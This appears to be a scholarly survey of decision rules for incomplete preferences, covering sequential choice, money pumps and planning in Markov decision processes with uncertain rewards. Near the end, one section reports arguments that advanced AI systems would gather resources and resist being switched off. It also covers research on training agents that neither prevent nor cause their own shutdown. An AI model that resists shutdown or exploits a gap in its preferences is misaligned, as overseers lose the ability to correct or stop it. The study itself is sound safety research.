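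They apply the rule to a walker who only partly trusts her probabilities. Her credal set allows a 10% chance that the weather and forecast follow some completely unknown distribution. Maximality still permits only taking the waterproof after a forecast of rain and only going without it after a dry forecast, so only one of the four plans that include buying the newspaper remains. They then compare that plan with the two that skip the newspaper. If the newspaper costs less than 0.58, she should buy it. If it costs more than 1.58, she should not, and she may take the waterproof or leave it. Between those prices, the rule permits all three plans.

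Huntley and Troffaes prove that this method gives the same plans as the normal form in every tree exactly when the rule meets four conditions:

- A rejected option stays rejected when the menu gains options (condition alpha).
- Deleting rejected options does not change which of the others the rule permits.
- If two options yield the same results in every state that is still possible, the rule treats them alike. (The proof needs a slightly weaker version.)
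- If the rule rejects x from a menu A, it also rejects the lottery between x and z when every option in A is combined with z in the same way.

As we saw, all three rules satisfy alpha and the condition about deletions. The condition about identical results is also easy to meet. The last condition is one half of the independence condition, and it allows an agent to discard part of a plan without looking at the rest of the tree.

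For maximality, suppose the manager reaches a decision node with probability p > 0, and t dominates s there. Replacing s with t raises the value of her whole plan by p(u(t) − u(s)) under each utility u, so every plan containing s is dominated and she loses nothing by discarding s. For E-admissibility, suppose a whole plan has a witness u. Each part of the plan must be best under u at the node where it starts, because otherwise replacing that part would improve the whole plan under u. So u is a witness for every part, and no part is ever discarded. Huntley and Troffaes reach the same result by treating E-admissibility as a union of rules that each maximise expected utility under one distribution.

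Both arguments need p to be positive. For credal sets, Huntley and Troffaes assume that every distribution gives every state a positive probability.

The method saves more work when the rule rejects more plans. In the manager's two-year problem, the rule rejects nothing in the second year, so all nine plans reach the final comparison. The method saves more in Huntley and Troffaes's example of an oil prospector who can pay for a test before deciding whether to drill. The normal form compares ten plans at once, while backward induction compares two at a time, with three at the last step, and leaves only the plan to drill without testing. But when the agent's values or beliefs are very indefinite, the stored sets of plans can become unmanageable, and large problems then need other algorithms.

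### Interval dominance and worst-case choice

Interval dominance violates the lottery condition. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the manager gets to choose between (5, 5) and (4, 4), or receives (0, 20) with no choice to make. If she gets to choose, interval dominance rejects (4, 4), because its highest value is 4 and the lowest value of (5, 5) is 5. At the start, however, she has two plans:

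- take (5, 5) if given the choice, worth (2.5, 12.5)
- take (4, 4) if given the choice, worth (2, 12)

Interval dominance permits both plans because the lower plan can be worth as much as 12 and the better plan as little as 2.5. The better plan is worth 0.5 more under each utility, but the outcome (0, 20) spreads each plan's values over a range of 10. Interval dominance would reject the lower plan only if the chance of getting the choice were above 20/21, or about 95%.

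Backward induction discards (4, 4) and keeps only the better plan, so its answer is clearly preferable here. More generally, Huntley and Troffaes report that backward induction with interval dominance never keeps a plan that interval dominance would reject from the full list. An agent who wants to use a stricter rule, such as maximality or E-admissibility, can first apply interval dominance at every node, which takes little computation, and then apply the stricter rule to the surviving plans. The result is exactly the set that the stricter rule would have permitted from the full list.

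Γ-maximin, which chooses the option with the highest worst value, violates the same condition with worse consequences. Huntley and Troffaes give an example with two probability distributions, translated here into two utilities. If a fair coin lands heads, the agent chooses between (−0.4, 1.4) and (0, 0). If it lands tails, the agent receives (1.4, −0.4). At the start, planning to take (−0.4, 1.4) is worth (0.5, 0.5), and planning to take (0, 0) is worth (0.7, −0.2), so Γ-maximin chooses the first plan. After the coin lands heads, it chooses (0, 0) instead, because the worst value of (−0.4, 1.4) is −0.4.

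If the agent may also take (0, 0) after tails, backward induction produces a dominated plan. Under Γ-maximin, the agent rejects the risky option at both nodes because its worst value is −0.4, so the only plan left is worth (0, 0). Taking the risky option both times would have been worth (0.5, 0.5), because the two risks cancel. Backward induction eliminates each risky option before the two are considered together. Γ-maximin with backward induction can therefore lose every plan that Γ-maximin would choose from the full list, whereas interval dominance applied to that list keeps too many.

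### Subtree perfectness

Maximality and E-admissibility pass the test of backward induction but fail a stronger one, called subtree perfectness. A subtree is the part of a decision tree that starts at a given node. We can solve the whole tree and look at what the permitted plans do within the subtree, or we can solve the subtree on its own. A rule is subtree perfect if the two answers always agree at any node that some permitted plan reaches. Huntley and Troffaes adapted the idea from Reinhard Selten's subgame perfectness, a similar requirement for games with several players.

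Suppose the manager can fund the screening programme f = (1, 0) now, or wait and later choose between the ward g = (0, 1) and the clinic h = (0.4, 0.4). If she chooses among whole plans, her options are f, g and h, and E-admissibility permits only f and g. If she waits, only g and h remain, and E-admissibility then permits the clinic as well as the ward, even though no permitted plan includes the clinic. The clinic is optimal at that point only if u₁ has a weight of at least 0.6, and under every such weight funding screening at the start would have been better.

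Maximality permits all three plans in this tree, but in a similar tree it permits a choice at a later step that it rules out as part of a whole plan. Suppose she can fund the better-equipped screening programme f⁺ = (1.1, 0.1) now, or choose between f and g later. Since f⁺ dominates f, maximality permits no plan that includes f, but it permits f at the later node.

In an example from Huntley and Troffaes, a diner can take scones, worth (2, 2), or refuse them and then choose between cake, worth (3, −3), and ice cream, worth (1, 1). Both cake and ice cream are permitted at the second choice. If she refuses the scones and then takes the ice cream, she ends up with something worse than the scones under both utilities.

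Maximality and E-admissibility do have a weaker property, because backward induction works for them. If a plan is permitted at the start, the rest of it is permitted at every node it reaches. An agent using either rule can therefore always carry out the plan it adopted without breaking the rule, though the rule may also permit it to depart from the plan. Interval dominance lacks this property, since it permits the plan of taking (4, 4) at the start but forbids taking (4, 4) when the agent reaches that choice.

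### Why almost every rule fails

In a companion paper, *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (2011), Huntley and Troffaes show that a rule is subtree perfect in general if it is subtree perfect on two small kinds of tree. One kind has two decision nodes in a row, and the other has a chance node that leads either to a decision node or to a fixed outcome.

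Let B be a menu and A a smaller menu inside it. We build a tree with two decision nodes by putting the options in A behind the second node and offering the rest of B at the first. Solving the whole tree gives C(B), and the part of this that lies behind the second node is C(B) ∩ A. Solving the second node alone gives C(A). Subtree perfectness therefore requires

C(A) = C(B) ∩ A whenever C(B) ∩ A is not empty.

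This condition combines alpha with beta, so it holds only for a rule that picks the top options in a complete ranking. The tree with a chance node also requires the full independence condition. A third, more technical condition requires the rule to treat options alike if they have the same results in every state that is still possible.

The proof of the converse builds up from small trees to large ones. Suppose the conditions hold and we have shown that each branch of a tree is subtree perfect. If the tree starts with a chance node, its permitted plans are all the combinations of permitted plans from the branches. If it starts with a decision node, they are all the permitted plans from the branches that contain an overall winner. In both cases, restricting the solution to a branch gives exactly the solution of that branch, so the whole tree is subtree perfect.

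By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a complete ranking that satisfies independence and continuity amounts to maximising expected utility. Huntley and Troffaes conclude that almost no choice function apart from expected utility is subtree perfect in general, though there are exceptions. For example, a manager who ranks options by patient numbers and uses quality only to break ties violates continuity but passes both tests. A rule that permits everything also passes both. Expected utility itself can fail if a branch has probability zero, because the agent is indifferent at the start to what they would do there.

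The economist Peter Hammond made a similar argument in 1988 for choosing at each node. He showed that if an agent's behaviour is consistent across subtrees and depends only on the consequences available, it must come from a complete ranking. Counting this as a separate objection to incomplete values would be circular, because the tree with two decision nodes requires a complete ranking by construction. Someone who rejects beta, as Bradley does, already has a reason to reject subtree perfectness, but the scones example shows that doing so has a practical drawback.

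### Exceptions

Some rules are subtree perfect if we restrict the trees. Huntley and Troffaes point out that in many real problems, we observe some data and then make a single decision. Maximality and E-admissibility are both subtree perfect when one branch of a chance node leads to a decision and the other to a fixed outcome, provided the relevant probabilities are positive.

For E-admissibility, this also holds when every branch contains a single decision. If u is a witness for x at one node, the agent can choose x there and an option that is best under u at each of the other nodes. That plan is best under u overall, so x belongs to a permitted plan.

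Maximality does not have this guarantee, because x may have no witness. Suppose the manager chooses from f, g and the clinic h if a fair coin lands heads, and from f, g and c = (0.5, 0.5) if it lands tails. Maximality permits the clinic after heads, but every plan that includes it is dominated:

| Plan with the clinic (heads, tails) | Value | Better plan | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| h, f | (0.7, 0.2) | f, c | (0.75, 0.25) |
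| h, c | (0.45, 0.45) | f, g | (0.5, 0.5) |
| h, g | (0.2, 0.7) | g, c | (0.25, 0.75) |

The choices after tails let her balance f or g against something else, much as a coin toss between them would. This supports Levi's complaint about options without witnesses, since the clinic can become indefensible even when no new option is added at the node where she would choose it.

Γ-maximin is subtree perfect if we restrict the set, rather than the tree, so that the worst cases after heads and after tails can, roughly speaking, occur together. This can be reasonable for beliefs, since an agent may assess the probabilities after each event separately. It is harder to justify for values, because the set would have to include utilities that agree with u₁ after heads and with u₂ after tails, and few people's values depend on a coin toss.

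### Whether to commit to a plan

The simplest way to avoid the losses in the two-year example is to choose a permitted plan at the start and keep to it. Neither maximality nor E-admissibility will later forbid any of its steps. However, Huntley and Troffaes acknowledge that only the agent's own resolve stops it from abandoning the plan at the next node. They suggest that a normal form solution, which selects whole plans, may be acceptable only when the agent cannot change its mind, for instance because it has instructed other people to carry out the plan. Choosing whole plans also permits some odd plans, such as paying for a weather report before treating an allergy.

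If new options appear halfway through a problem, an agent using a subtree perfect rule has to solve only the part that remains. An agent using maximality or E-admissibility may have to reconsider the whole tree, including options it has refused and events that did not happen. Huntley and Troffaes consider subtree perfectness desirable and advise thinking carefully before giving it up.

For someone who wants both subtree perfectness and incomplete values, *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* recommends Seidenfeld's approach, which marks permitted branches at each node instead of permitted plans. Working backwards, the agent treats any later node with several permitted options as a chance node, with complete ignorance about which option it will take. This makes its forecast of its own behaviour realistic, but it does not rule out every bad sequence.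 The diner may refuse the scones because she might later choose the cake, which is best under one of her utilities, and then take the ice cream anyway.

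## Sequences of trades that leave the agent worse off

In the two-year example, the hospital manager lost value although nobody was exploiting her. In a money pump, a trader profits from the same weakness. Suppose the board has promised her the better-equipped screening programme, A = (1.1, 0.1). She may swap it for the ward, B = (0, 1), and may then swap the ward for the ordinary screening programme, A⁻ = (1, 0). If she makes both swaps, she ends up with A⁻ instead of A, which is better by 0.1 under both utilities.

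*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) credits this pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) starts from it to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

### What the pump assumes

The pump needs A to dominate A⁻ and B to be incomparable with both. To get from there to a charge of irrationality, Gustafsson needs several further premises:

- The manager knows from the start which swaps will be on offer. Losing to a better-informed trader would not show that anything is wrong with her preferences.
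- Her preferences stay the same throughout.
- When she decides on the second swap, only the options she can still reach matter. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
- It is irrational to end up knowingly with A⁻ when she could have kept A for nothing.
- If certain preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational everywhere, even if the situation never arises.

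The table shows what each rule permits when the manager applies it to one choice at a time.

| Choice | Maximality | E-admissibility | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A or take B | Both | Both | Both |
| Keep B or take A⁻ | Both | Both | Both |
| Keep A or take A⁻ | Only A | Only A | Both |

All three rules permit both swaps. Interval dominance also permits swapping directly, without going through the ward, because, as we saw, it permits the ordinary screening programme when the better-equipped one is available.

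However, no rule requires either swap, so Gustafsson calls the pump "non-forcing". A trader can't rely on it, since the manager may stop at B. Each swap that maximality or E-admissibility does require raises the value under every utility, so a series of required swaps can't leave the agent worse off. Similarly, Schervish and colleagues prove that a finite number of bets can't add up to a sure loss if the rule requires the agent to prefer each one to not betting.

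She could decide to swap only when a rule requires it, as John Wentworth proposed in *Why Subagents?* (2019). That blocks the pump, but it fails when the swaps run the other way. If she starts with A⁻ and may swap it for B and then B for A, she refuses the first swap because B isn't better than A⁻, so she keeps A⁻ when two swaps would have given her A.

### Foresight

A manager who looks ahead sees that the first swap can lead to B or to A⁻. Neither is better than A, and A⁻ is worse, so Gustafsson concludes that the manager should refuse the swap.

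His more careful argument starts from the claim that making both swaps is irrational. If a sequence of choices is irrational, at least one of the choices must be. It can't be the second, because A is no longer available by then and A⁻ is not worse than B, so it must be the first. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent later does, so the first swap is irrational even if she would have kept the ward.

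This repair requires knowledge of the later offers but no memory. Oddly, the manager is permitted to choose the ward over A in a direct choice, but not when a later offer of A⁻ is attached, even if she is certain that she would turn that offer down.

Foresight also makes her vulnerable to a worse pump. Let A⁻⁻ = (0.9, −0.1) be a still poorer screening programme and B⁻ = (−0.1, 0.9) a slightly poorer ward. The manager holds A, and a trader offers A⁻, A⁻⁻, B and B⁻ in that order, stopping as soon as she accepts one. If she refuses all four, she keeps A. Working backwards:

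1. At the last offer, she may keep A or take B⁻, since they are incomparable.
2. At the third offer, accepting gives her B. Refusing leads to A, which is no better than B, or to B⁻, which is worse. So she accepts.
3. At the second offer, she therefore chooses between A⁻⁻ and B, and may take either.
4. At the first offer, accepting gives her A⁻. Refusing leads to B, which is no better, or to A⁻⁻, which is worse. So she accepts.

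This time her rule requires her to give up A for A⁻ at the first step. Gustafsson adds that a trader could extend the scheme backwards until she pays a large sum to stop the offers, provided that small payments never settle the comparison between the two kinds of programme.

### Keeping to a plan

If the manager applies maximality or E-admissibility to whole plans, she may keep A, or take the ward and keep it, but she may not make both swaps. In the four-offer scheme, too, every permitted plan ends with A or B. To carry out her plan, she has to remember which plan she chose.

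Critics question whether a past plan should bind an agent. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz grants that an agent that always keeps to its plans cannot be exploited, but argues that rationality doesn't require keeping to them, because it applies to single actions and not to whole sequences.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, makes a similar argument against imprecise beliefs. An agent whose probability for rain ranges from 10% to 80% is offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But bet A has a negative expected value when the probability of rain is above 60%, and bet B when it is below 40%, so a permissive rule lets the agent refuse both. Elga finds it absurd that a rational agent could do this,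 though he admits he has no further argument for this view.

An agent can avoid the loss by planning to take bet B if she refuses bet A. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one case she has just refused bet A, and in the other she was never offered it. Her opinion about rain, her wealth and the payoffs of bet B are the same in both cases, so Elga sees no reason why she should have to take bet B in one but not the other.

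Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga has not shown that only exact probabilities satisfy his principle, and doubts the principle itself. In a 2014 reply, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise beliefs can choose rationally without them.

Someone who thinks Sally's history is irrelevant will accept Decision-Tree Separability. But this premise is more demanding for an agent with incomplete values. When two options are incomparable, her preferences don't favor either one, so using her history to decide doesn't override anything she cares about.

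### Keeping one witness

The two swaps are best under different weights. If w is the weight on u₁, then A is worth w + 0.1, B is worth 1 − w and A⁻ is worth w. Taking the ward (B) is best when w is at most 0.45, and giving it up for A⁻ is best when w is at least 0.5. The manager can avoid the pump by keeping only the weights that support her choices so far. Once she has taken the ward, her weights run from 0 to 0.45, and B is better than A⁻ under all of them. She has to remember the remaining range of weights, but not the options she refused.

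Elga considers the same repair for beliefs and rejects it because it changes the agent's opinion without new evidence. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of his paper, gives his example. An agent unsure about rain may wear either a poncho or a suede jacket. Under the repair, putting on the poncho would make the agent confident of rain, although its clothes don't affect the weather.

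The objection is weaker for values, because choosing the ward may be how the manager makes up her mind about quality, whereas her choices don't affect the weather. It would be stranger if that choice also settled every later conflict between quality and patient numbers. But each choice can narrow the range of weights further, so she may eventually be left with only one.

She could instead pick one weight at the start and never change it. That blocks every pump of this kind, but her preferences are then complete. Elga makes a similar objection to a rule that uses the midpoint of the agent's probabilities. If her probabilities for rain range from 10% to 80%, she must treat a ticket that pays $100 if it rains as worth exactly $45, which is the kind of precision that imprecise beliefs were meant to avoid.

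The repair also doesn't work with every rule. Under maximality, the manager may choose the clinic from her original menu, but no weight makes the clinic best, so that choice would leave her with no weights.

### Refusing anything worse than an option already turned down

Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. To follow it, the agent only needs to remember, at each decision, what it has turned down. A manager who swapped A for the ward (B) then refuses A⁻, because it is worse than A, which she turned down. Her preferences don't rank A⁻ above B, so she gives up nothing she prefers by refusing.

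The rule blocks the four-offer scheme too. A manager who has refused A⁻ will not take A⁻⁻, and one who has refused B will not take B⁻. So refusing the first offer can lead only to A or B, and A⁻ is no longer the safer choice. She has to remember the options she has turned down, except any that are dominated by another of them. "Worse" here must mean dominated, because under interval dominance A⁻ would not be worse than A and the rule would have no effect.

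Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences. Suppose an agent with foresight turns down X and moves on to a choice between Y and Z. It would do this only if at least one of them was not worse than X. Now suppose the rule forbids Y, because Y is worse than X, and leaves Z. The agent cannot prefer Y to Z, because Z would then be worse than Y and so also worse than X, and the agent would not have turned X down.

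The proof assumes transitive preferences, foresight and full knowledge of the offers, and it doesn't cover trades with chance outcomes. Suppose the manager gives up A for a coin toss that yields (3, 3) on heads and, on tails, a choice between (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.05). The toss is a good gamble under both utilities. If it lands tails, though, both remaining options are worse than A, and the rule forbids her to take either. To repair the rule, she would have to compare whole plans, including what would have happened after heads.

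Gustafsson's objection to using past choices as a guide applies here. He argues that once A is gone, the fact that she could have had it is a sunk cost. The comparison is only partly fair. People commit the sunk-cost fallacy when they continue with something even though stopping would be better from that point on, for example by finishing a bad meal because they have paid for it. But the agent uses Thornley's rule only to choose between options that her preferences leave open.

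### Giving up ordering or giving up independence

Seidenfeld (1988) argued in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* that an agent that gives up independence but keeps a complete ranking is incoherent in sequential choices, while an agent that gives up ordering, as in Levi's theory, need not be. His argument depends on what happens when one option replaces another that the agent considers equally good.

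Under Γ-maximin, exchanges to which a manager is indifferent can leave her worse off. Suppose the weight on u₁ ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. The screening programme f = (1, 0) and the ward g = (0, 1) each have a lowest value of 0.25, so Γ-maximin ranks them equal to c = (0.25, 0.25). A coin toss between f and g is worth 0.5 at every weight. If the manager may exchange the result for c after the toss, she is indifferent to doing so, whether the result is f or g. But if she would make the exchange in both cases, the toss is worth only 0.25. Its value at the start therefore depends on how she will later make choices she is indifferent about.

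If c is improved to (0.3, 0.3), she will exchange both f and g for it. At the start, she would give up as much as 0.2 to have those later offers withdrawn.

Under E-admissibility, two options are equally good only if they tie under every utility in U. Replacing one with the other in any lottery then leaves the lottery's value unchanged under every utility, because that value is a probability-weighted average of the values of the options in the lottery. The options that cause problems for Γ-maximin do not tie under every utility. At a weight of 0.5, for example, f is worth 0.5 and c is worth only 0.25.

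The argument has not persuaded everyone. Edward McClennen, who supports giving up independence according to an *Editors' Note* to the debate, was among those who replied to it. A critic of independence can object that a permitted option need not remain permitted when its later parts are replaced with equally good ones. Seidenfeld offered a separate proof that it does, which Rabinowicz argued was invalid. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (Steele 2010) finds the argument more persuasive than its critics have assumed, but identifies how to model these later choices between indifferent branches as the main issue.

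E-admissibility can still permit choices that leave the manager worse off. With c improved to (0.3, 0.3), it permits the exchange after heads, because c is best when the weight on u₁ is below 0.3, and after tails, because c is best when the weight is above 0.7. A manager who exchanges in either case gets (0.3, 0.3) although (0.5, 0.5) was available. E-admissibility doesn't require these exchanges, as Γ-maximin does.

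Levi accepted that consequence. In a passage that Elga quotes, he denied that an agent facing two decisions must optimise by the same probability distribution in both. He thought this requirement would make an agent's judgements too rigid over time. In *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books*, he also argued that money-pump arguments do not establish that rational preferences are free of cycles. On this view, a loss over several steps does not show that any one of the choices was wrong. The view is consistent, but it offers little help to a manager who wants to avoid the loss.

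### Would an AI system complete its own preferences?

Writers on AI safety have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They argue that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, and that sufficiently advanced agents won't do this and so will maximise expected utility. Many of them add that such agents would tend to gather resources and resist being switched off.

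Thornley denies that any theorem supports the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that preferences are complete and is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern beliefs and place no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it also assumes complete preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps come closest to supporting the first step, but they rest on premises such as Decision-Tree Separability, and his money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness.

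Gustafsson can ignore how likely a money pump is, because he asks only whether some possible situation would show that the preferences are irrational. Someone predicting what AI systems will be like also has to ask whether they will face such situations, and whether facing them will change their preferences. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales also rejects the argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility because it will avoid exploitation, though he thinks the way the argument fails helps us understand how to model advanced systems.

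Wentworth and David Lorell give a different reason to expect completeness in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They model an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee with one member for each utility, where any member can veto a swap. Suppose the manager will receive one of two offers, each with probability one half. One changes her position by (−1, 3) and the other by (3, −1). Each offer is bad for one member, so the committee vetoes both and gains nothing. But if the members agree beforehand to accept whichever offer arrives, each expects to gain 1. Both therefore want the agreement, which gives the agent preferences it lacked. Wentworth and Lorell expect an agent to keep making such commitments, randomizing where necessary, until the only gaps left in its preferences concern choices it will never face.

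Thornley replies that they consider only a short-sighted veto, and that other rules for incomplete preferences avoid dominated strategies. Sami Petersen develops such a rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Roughly, the agent considers all its plans at the start and afterwards follows only those that no other plan dominated at that point. Petersen argues that the rule protects the agent from money pumps without completing its preferences.

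In the example with two offers, choosing among plans rules out refusing both, which is worth (0, 0), because accepting both is worth (1, 1). But it still permits accepting only the first offer, worth (−0.5, 1.5), or only the second, worth (1.5, −0.5). The manager can therefore avoid the loss without complete preferences, so Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion is too strong for this case.

Their argument is stronger when more offers are possible. Suppose the manager will receive one of ten equally likely offers. Accepting an offer lowers u₁ by 1 and raises u₂ by r, where r is a whole number from 1 to 10 that differs for each offer. A plan to accept the offer with r = 4 and refuse the one with r = 7 is dominated, because reversing those two decisions leaves expected u₁ unchanged and raises expected u₂ by 0.3. Under every undominated plan, she therefore accepts all the offers above some cut-off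 and refuses the rest. She may choose any cut-off, but once she has chosen it, she handles these offers exactly like someone with a fixed exchange rate between u₁ and u₂. Thornley's memory rule would not impose a cut-off, because she receives only one offer and so never turns down one to take another. The rule therefore permits the dominated plan.

Whether this counts as completing her preferences depends partly on the definition, since she could still pick a different cut-off in her next problem. The question matters more for an agent that makes one plan for its whole existence. If designers leave a gap in the agent's preferences so that it will not give up anything to delay its own shutdown, a plan with a fixed exchange rate across that gap could undo the precaution.

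### Training agents to keep a gap

Benavoli and colleagues describe the shutdown problem as designing agents that people can safely switch off, that neither prevent nor cause their own shutdown, and that still pursue their goals well while running. Thornley has developed a proposal to train agents to have preferences only between outcomes that last equally long. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the aim as an agent that chooses at random among the available lengths and does not tend to lengthen or shorten its run.

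For instance, such an agent prefers collecting three coins in four moves to collecting two in four moves, but has no preference between either of these and collecting five coins in eight moves. These three outcomes can serve as A, A⁻ and B in the pump.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), by Thornley and four co-authors, describes tests of the method on simple agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that Cullen and colleagues trained deep reinforcement-learning agents. The agents move around small maps of squares, called gridworlds, and can extend the game by stepping on a button. The training reward scores an agent against the best result possible for the game length it chose, so a longer game earns nothing extra just for being longer. The reward also shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length over a series of games. If each repeat multiplied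 the reward by 0.9, an agent that played perfectly would earn 2 from two games of different lengths and 1.9 from two of the same length. An agent that can't tell which game in the series it is playing does best by randomising its choice of length.

Cullen and colleagues measure neutrality, which is highest when every possible game length is equally likely, and usefulness, which is how well the agent does given the length it ends up with. Suppose an agent is equally likely to play a short game or a long one, and collects every available coin in the short game but only three quarters of them in the long one. If usefulness is the average share of coins collected, the agent scores 0.875. The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both measures, and Cullen and colleagues call the method promising for removing resistance to shutdown.

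These measures can also be applied to a money pump in which an agent starts on a short three-coin route, may switch to a long five-coin route, and may then switch to a short two-coin route. If the agent switches with probability 0.5 at each opportunity, it finishes with three coins half the time, and with five coins or two coins a quarter of the time each. It therefore plays a short game with probability 0.75, and on average collects about 0.92 of the coins available at the length it plays. An agent that randomises only at the first switch and then stays on the long route plays each length half the time and collects every coin available at that length. A reward based on whole games therefore favours this second policy, which avoids the pump.

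It does so by violating Decision-Tree Separability. The two-coin route scores two thirds if the three-coin route was available at the start, and full marks if it wasn't, so whether the agent should take it depends on an option that is no longer available. In a gridworld, the designers fix the start of the game. An agent that runs for months has no obvious starting point, so its designers would have to choose how far back its comparisons should go.

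## Planning in Markov decision processes with uncertain rewards

An agent that runs for months faces too many decision points for anyone to draw the tree. Researchers usually model such problems as Markov decision processes, and gridworlds are a simple case. A Markov decision process consists of:

- a finite set S of states and a finite set A of actions
- the probability P(t | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state t
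- a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s
- the probability β(s) that the process starts in state s
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward once for every step of delay

A policy specifies what the agent does at each step. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy never randomises. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. With one reward function, some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal, and standard methods find it without comparing policies one by one. Comparing them all would be impractical even with 64 states and 5 actions, which allow 5⁶⁴ (about 5 × 10⁴⁴) deterministic stationary policies.

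### Reward sets

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2009, replace the single reward function with a set R of feasible reward functions. They say exact rewards are hard to state because people struggle to put numbers on the strength of their preferences, would have to do so for every state and action, and tend to confuse a state's reward with its usefulness for reaching other good states. R is a polytope, the set of solutions to a list of linear inequalities, which may come from an expert's bounds, answers to questions, or a person's observed behaviour.

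Designers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features,

r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₘφₘ(s, a),

and leave the weights open. For a hospital, φ₁ might count patients treated and φ₂ might score the quality of treatment. Each policy then has a vector of values V, with one discounted total per feature, and under the weights w it is worth w₁V₁ + … + wₘVₘ. So a policy is an option like any other, the set of all policies is the menu, and each list of weights is a utility function.

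*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with one state and three actions. We can treat it as the hospital manager's yearly choice between funding screening, with reward (3, 0), the ward, with reward (0, 3), and the clinic, with reward (1, 1). If γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 every year has a discounted total of 10, so funding the same programme for ever is worth (30, 0), (0, 30) or (10, 10) respectively.

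### What "nondominated" means

Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call a policy nondominated if, under some reward function in R, it is worth at least as much as every other policy. This is E-admissibility with reward functions in place of utility functions. Funding the clinic for ever is maximal among the manager's three stationary policies but, like the clinic on her original menu, it is not E-admissible, so it is dominated in Regan and Boutilier's sense.

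Other researchers use "undominated" for something closer to maximality. In Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, a policy is dominated only if a single other policy weakly dominates it. Roijers and colleagues call a policy undominated if it is optimal for some setting of a scalarization function, which turns a value vector into one number. This definition gives E-admissibility if the function is a weighted sum, and Li and colleagues' version for certain nonlinear functions.

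### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure f(s, a) of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. If the manager always funds screening, f is 10 for screening and 0 for the other two actions. The value of a policy is the sum of f(s, a)r(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in f.

Every occupancy measure satisfies one equation for each state t:

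Σₐ f(t, a) = β(t) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(t | s, a) f(s, a).

The left side counts visits to t, and the right side counts starts in t plus arrivals from any state. Conversely, any non-negative f that satisfies these equations comes from a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability f(s, a) divided by the sum of f over all actions in s.

Because the equations are linear, the average of two occupancy measures also satisfies them. Choosing between two policies by a fair coin toss therefore gives the same value vector as following a single stationary policy that randomises over actions. Suppose the first policy visits state s 8 times and always takes action a there, and the second visits it twice and always takes b. Their average has f(s, a) = 4 and f(s, b) = 1, so the stationary policy takes a in s with probability 4/5 = 0.8.

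If the agent can randomise, the occupancy measures form a convex polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies, and so do the value vectors. Choosing a policy is therefore equivalent to choosing a lottery over a finite list of deterministic policies. With this menu, maximality and E-admissibility select the same policies when the utility set is closed and convex, as R is, so the designer doesn't have to choose between them.

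However, randomising may be unacceptable, for example in a policy for treating patients, as Roijers and colleagues point out. A deterministic policy can sometimes serve the same purpose by alternating between options. If the manager alternates between screening and the ward, starting with screening, she gets about (15.8, 14.2), which beats the clinic's (10, 10) in both components. This works whenever γ is above 0.5. With a lower γ, later years are discounted so heavily that the value for the programme she funds second falls below the clinic's.

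### Coverage sets

Researchers in multi-objective planning have their own names for sets of policies that correspond closely to the sets the rules select. The table assumes that U contains every weighting of the objectives.

| Term | Policies in it | Corresponding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | All that are optimal for some weighting | E-admissibility |
| Convex coverage set | Enough of the hull to include an optimal policy for every weighting | E-admissibility, with redundant policies removed |
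| Pareto front | All that no other policy matches on every objective and beats on one | Maximality, using weak dominance |
| Pareto coverage set | One policy for each value vector on the front | The same, with duplicates removed |

(Here, "convex hull" means only the optimal part of the geometric convex hull.) If designers have narrowed R, the objectives in the table should be the values under the corners of R, because dominance at every corner implies dominance throughout R. R can have many corners, for example 4,096 when there are twelve reward parameters, each known to within an interval.

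According to Roijers and colleagues, a planner needs a Pareto coverage set only when the agent is not allowed to randomise and the user's preferences between value vectors may be nonlinear. In every other case, a convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies is enough, because lotteries between its members produce the rest of the front. The lotteries have to be between neighbouring policies, because mixing two from opposite ends of the front can give a worse result than a policy between them.

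Their example of nonlinear preferences is a mine owner who could dig for one mineral, for another, or for a little of both at a poorer site. The poorer site is never the most profitable, whatever the prices, but the owner may still prefer it so that every client gets something. The same preference would lead the manager to the clinic. Such preferences make planning harder because the agent needs to remember its past rewards, which an agent maximizing a weighted sum can ignore. Suppose the agent cares only about the smaller of two totals and can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5) to what it has. If it has (3, 3), it should add (4, 4) to reach (7, 7). If it has (5, 0), it should add (0, 5), because (5, 5) has a larger minimum than (9, 4).

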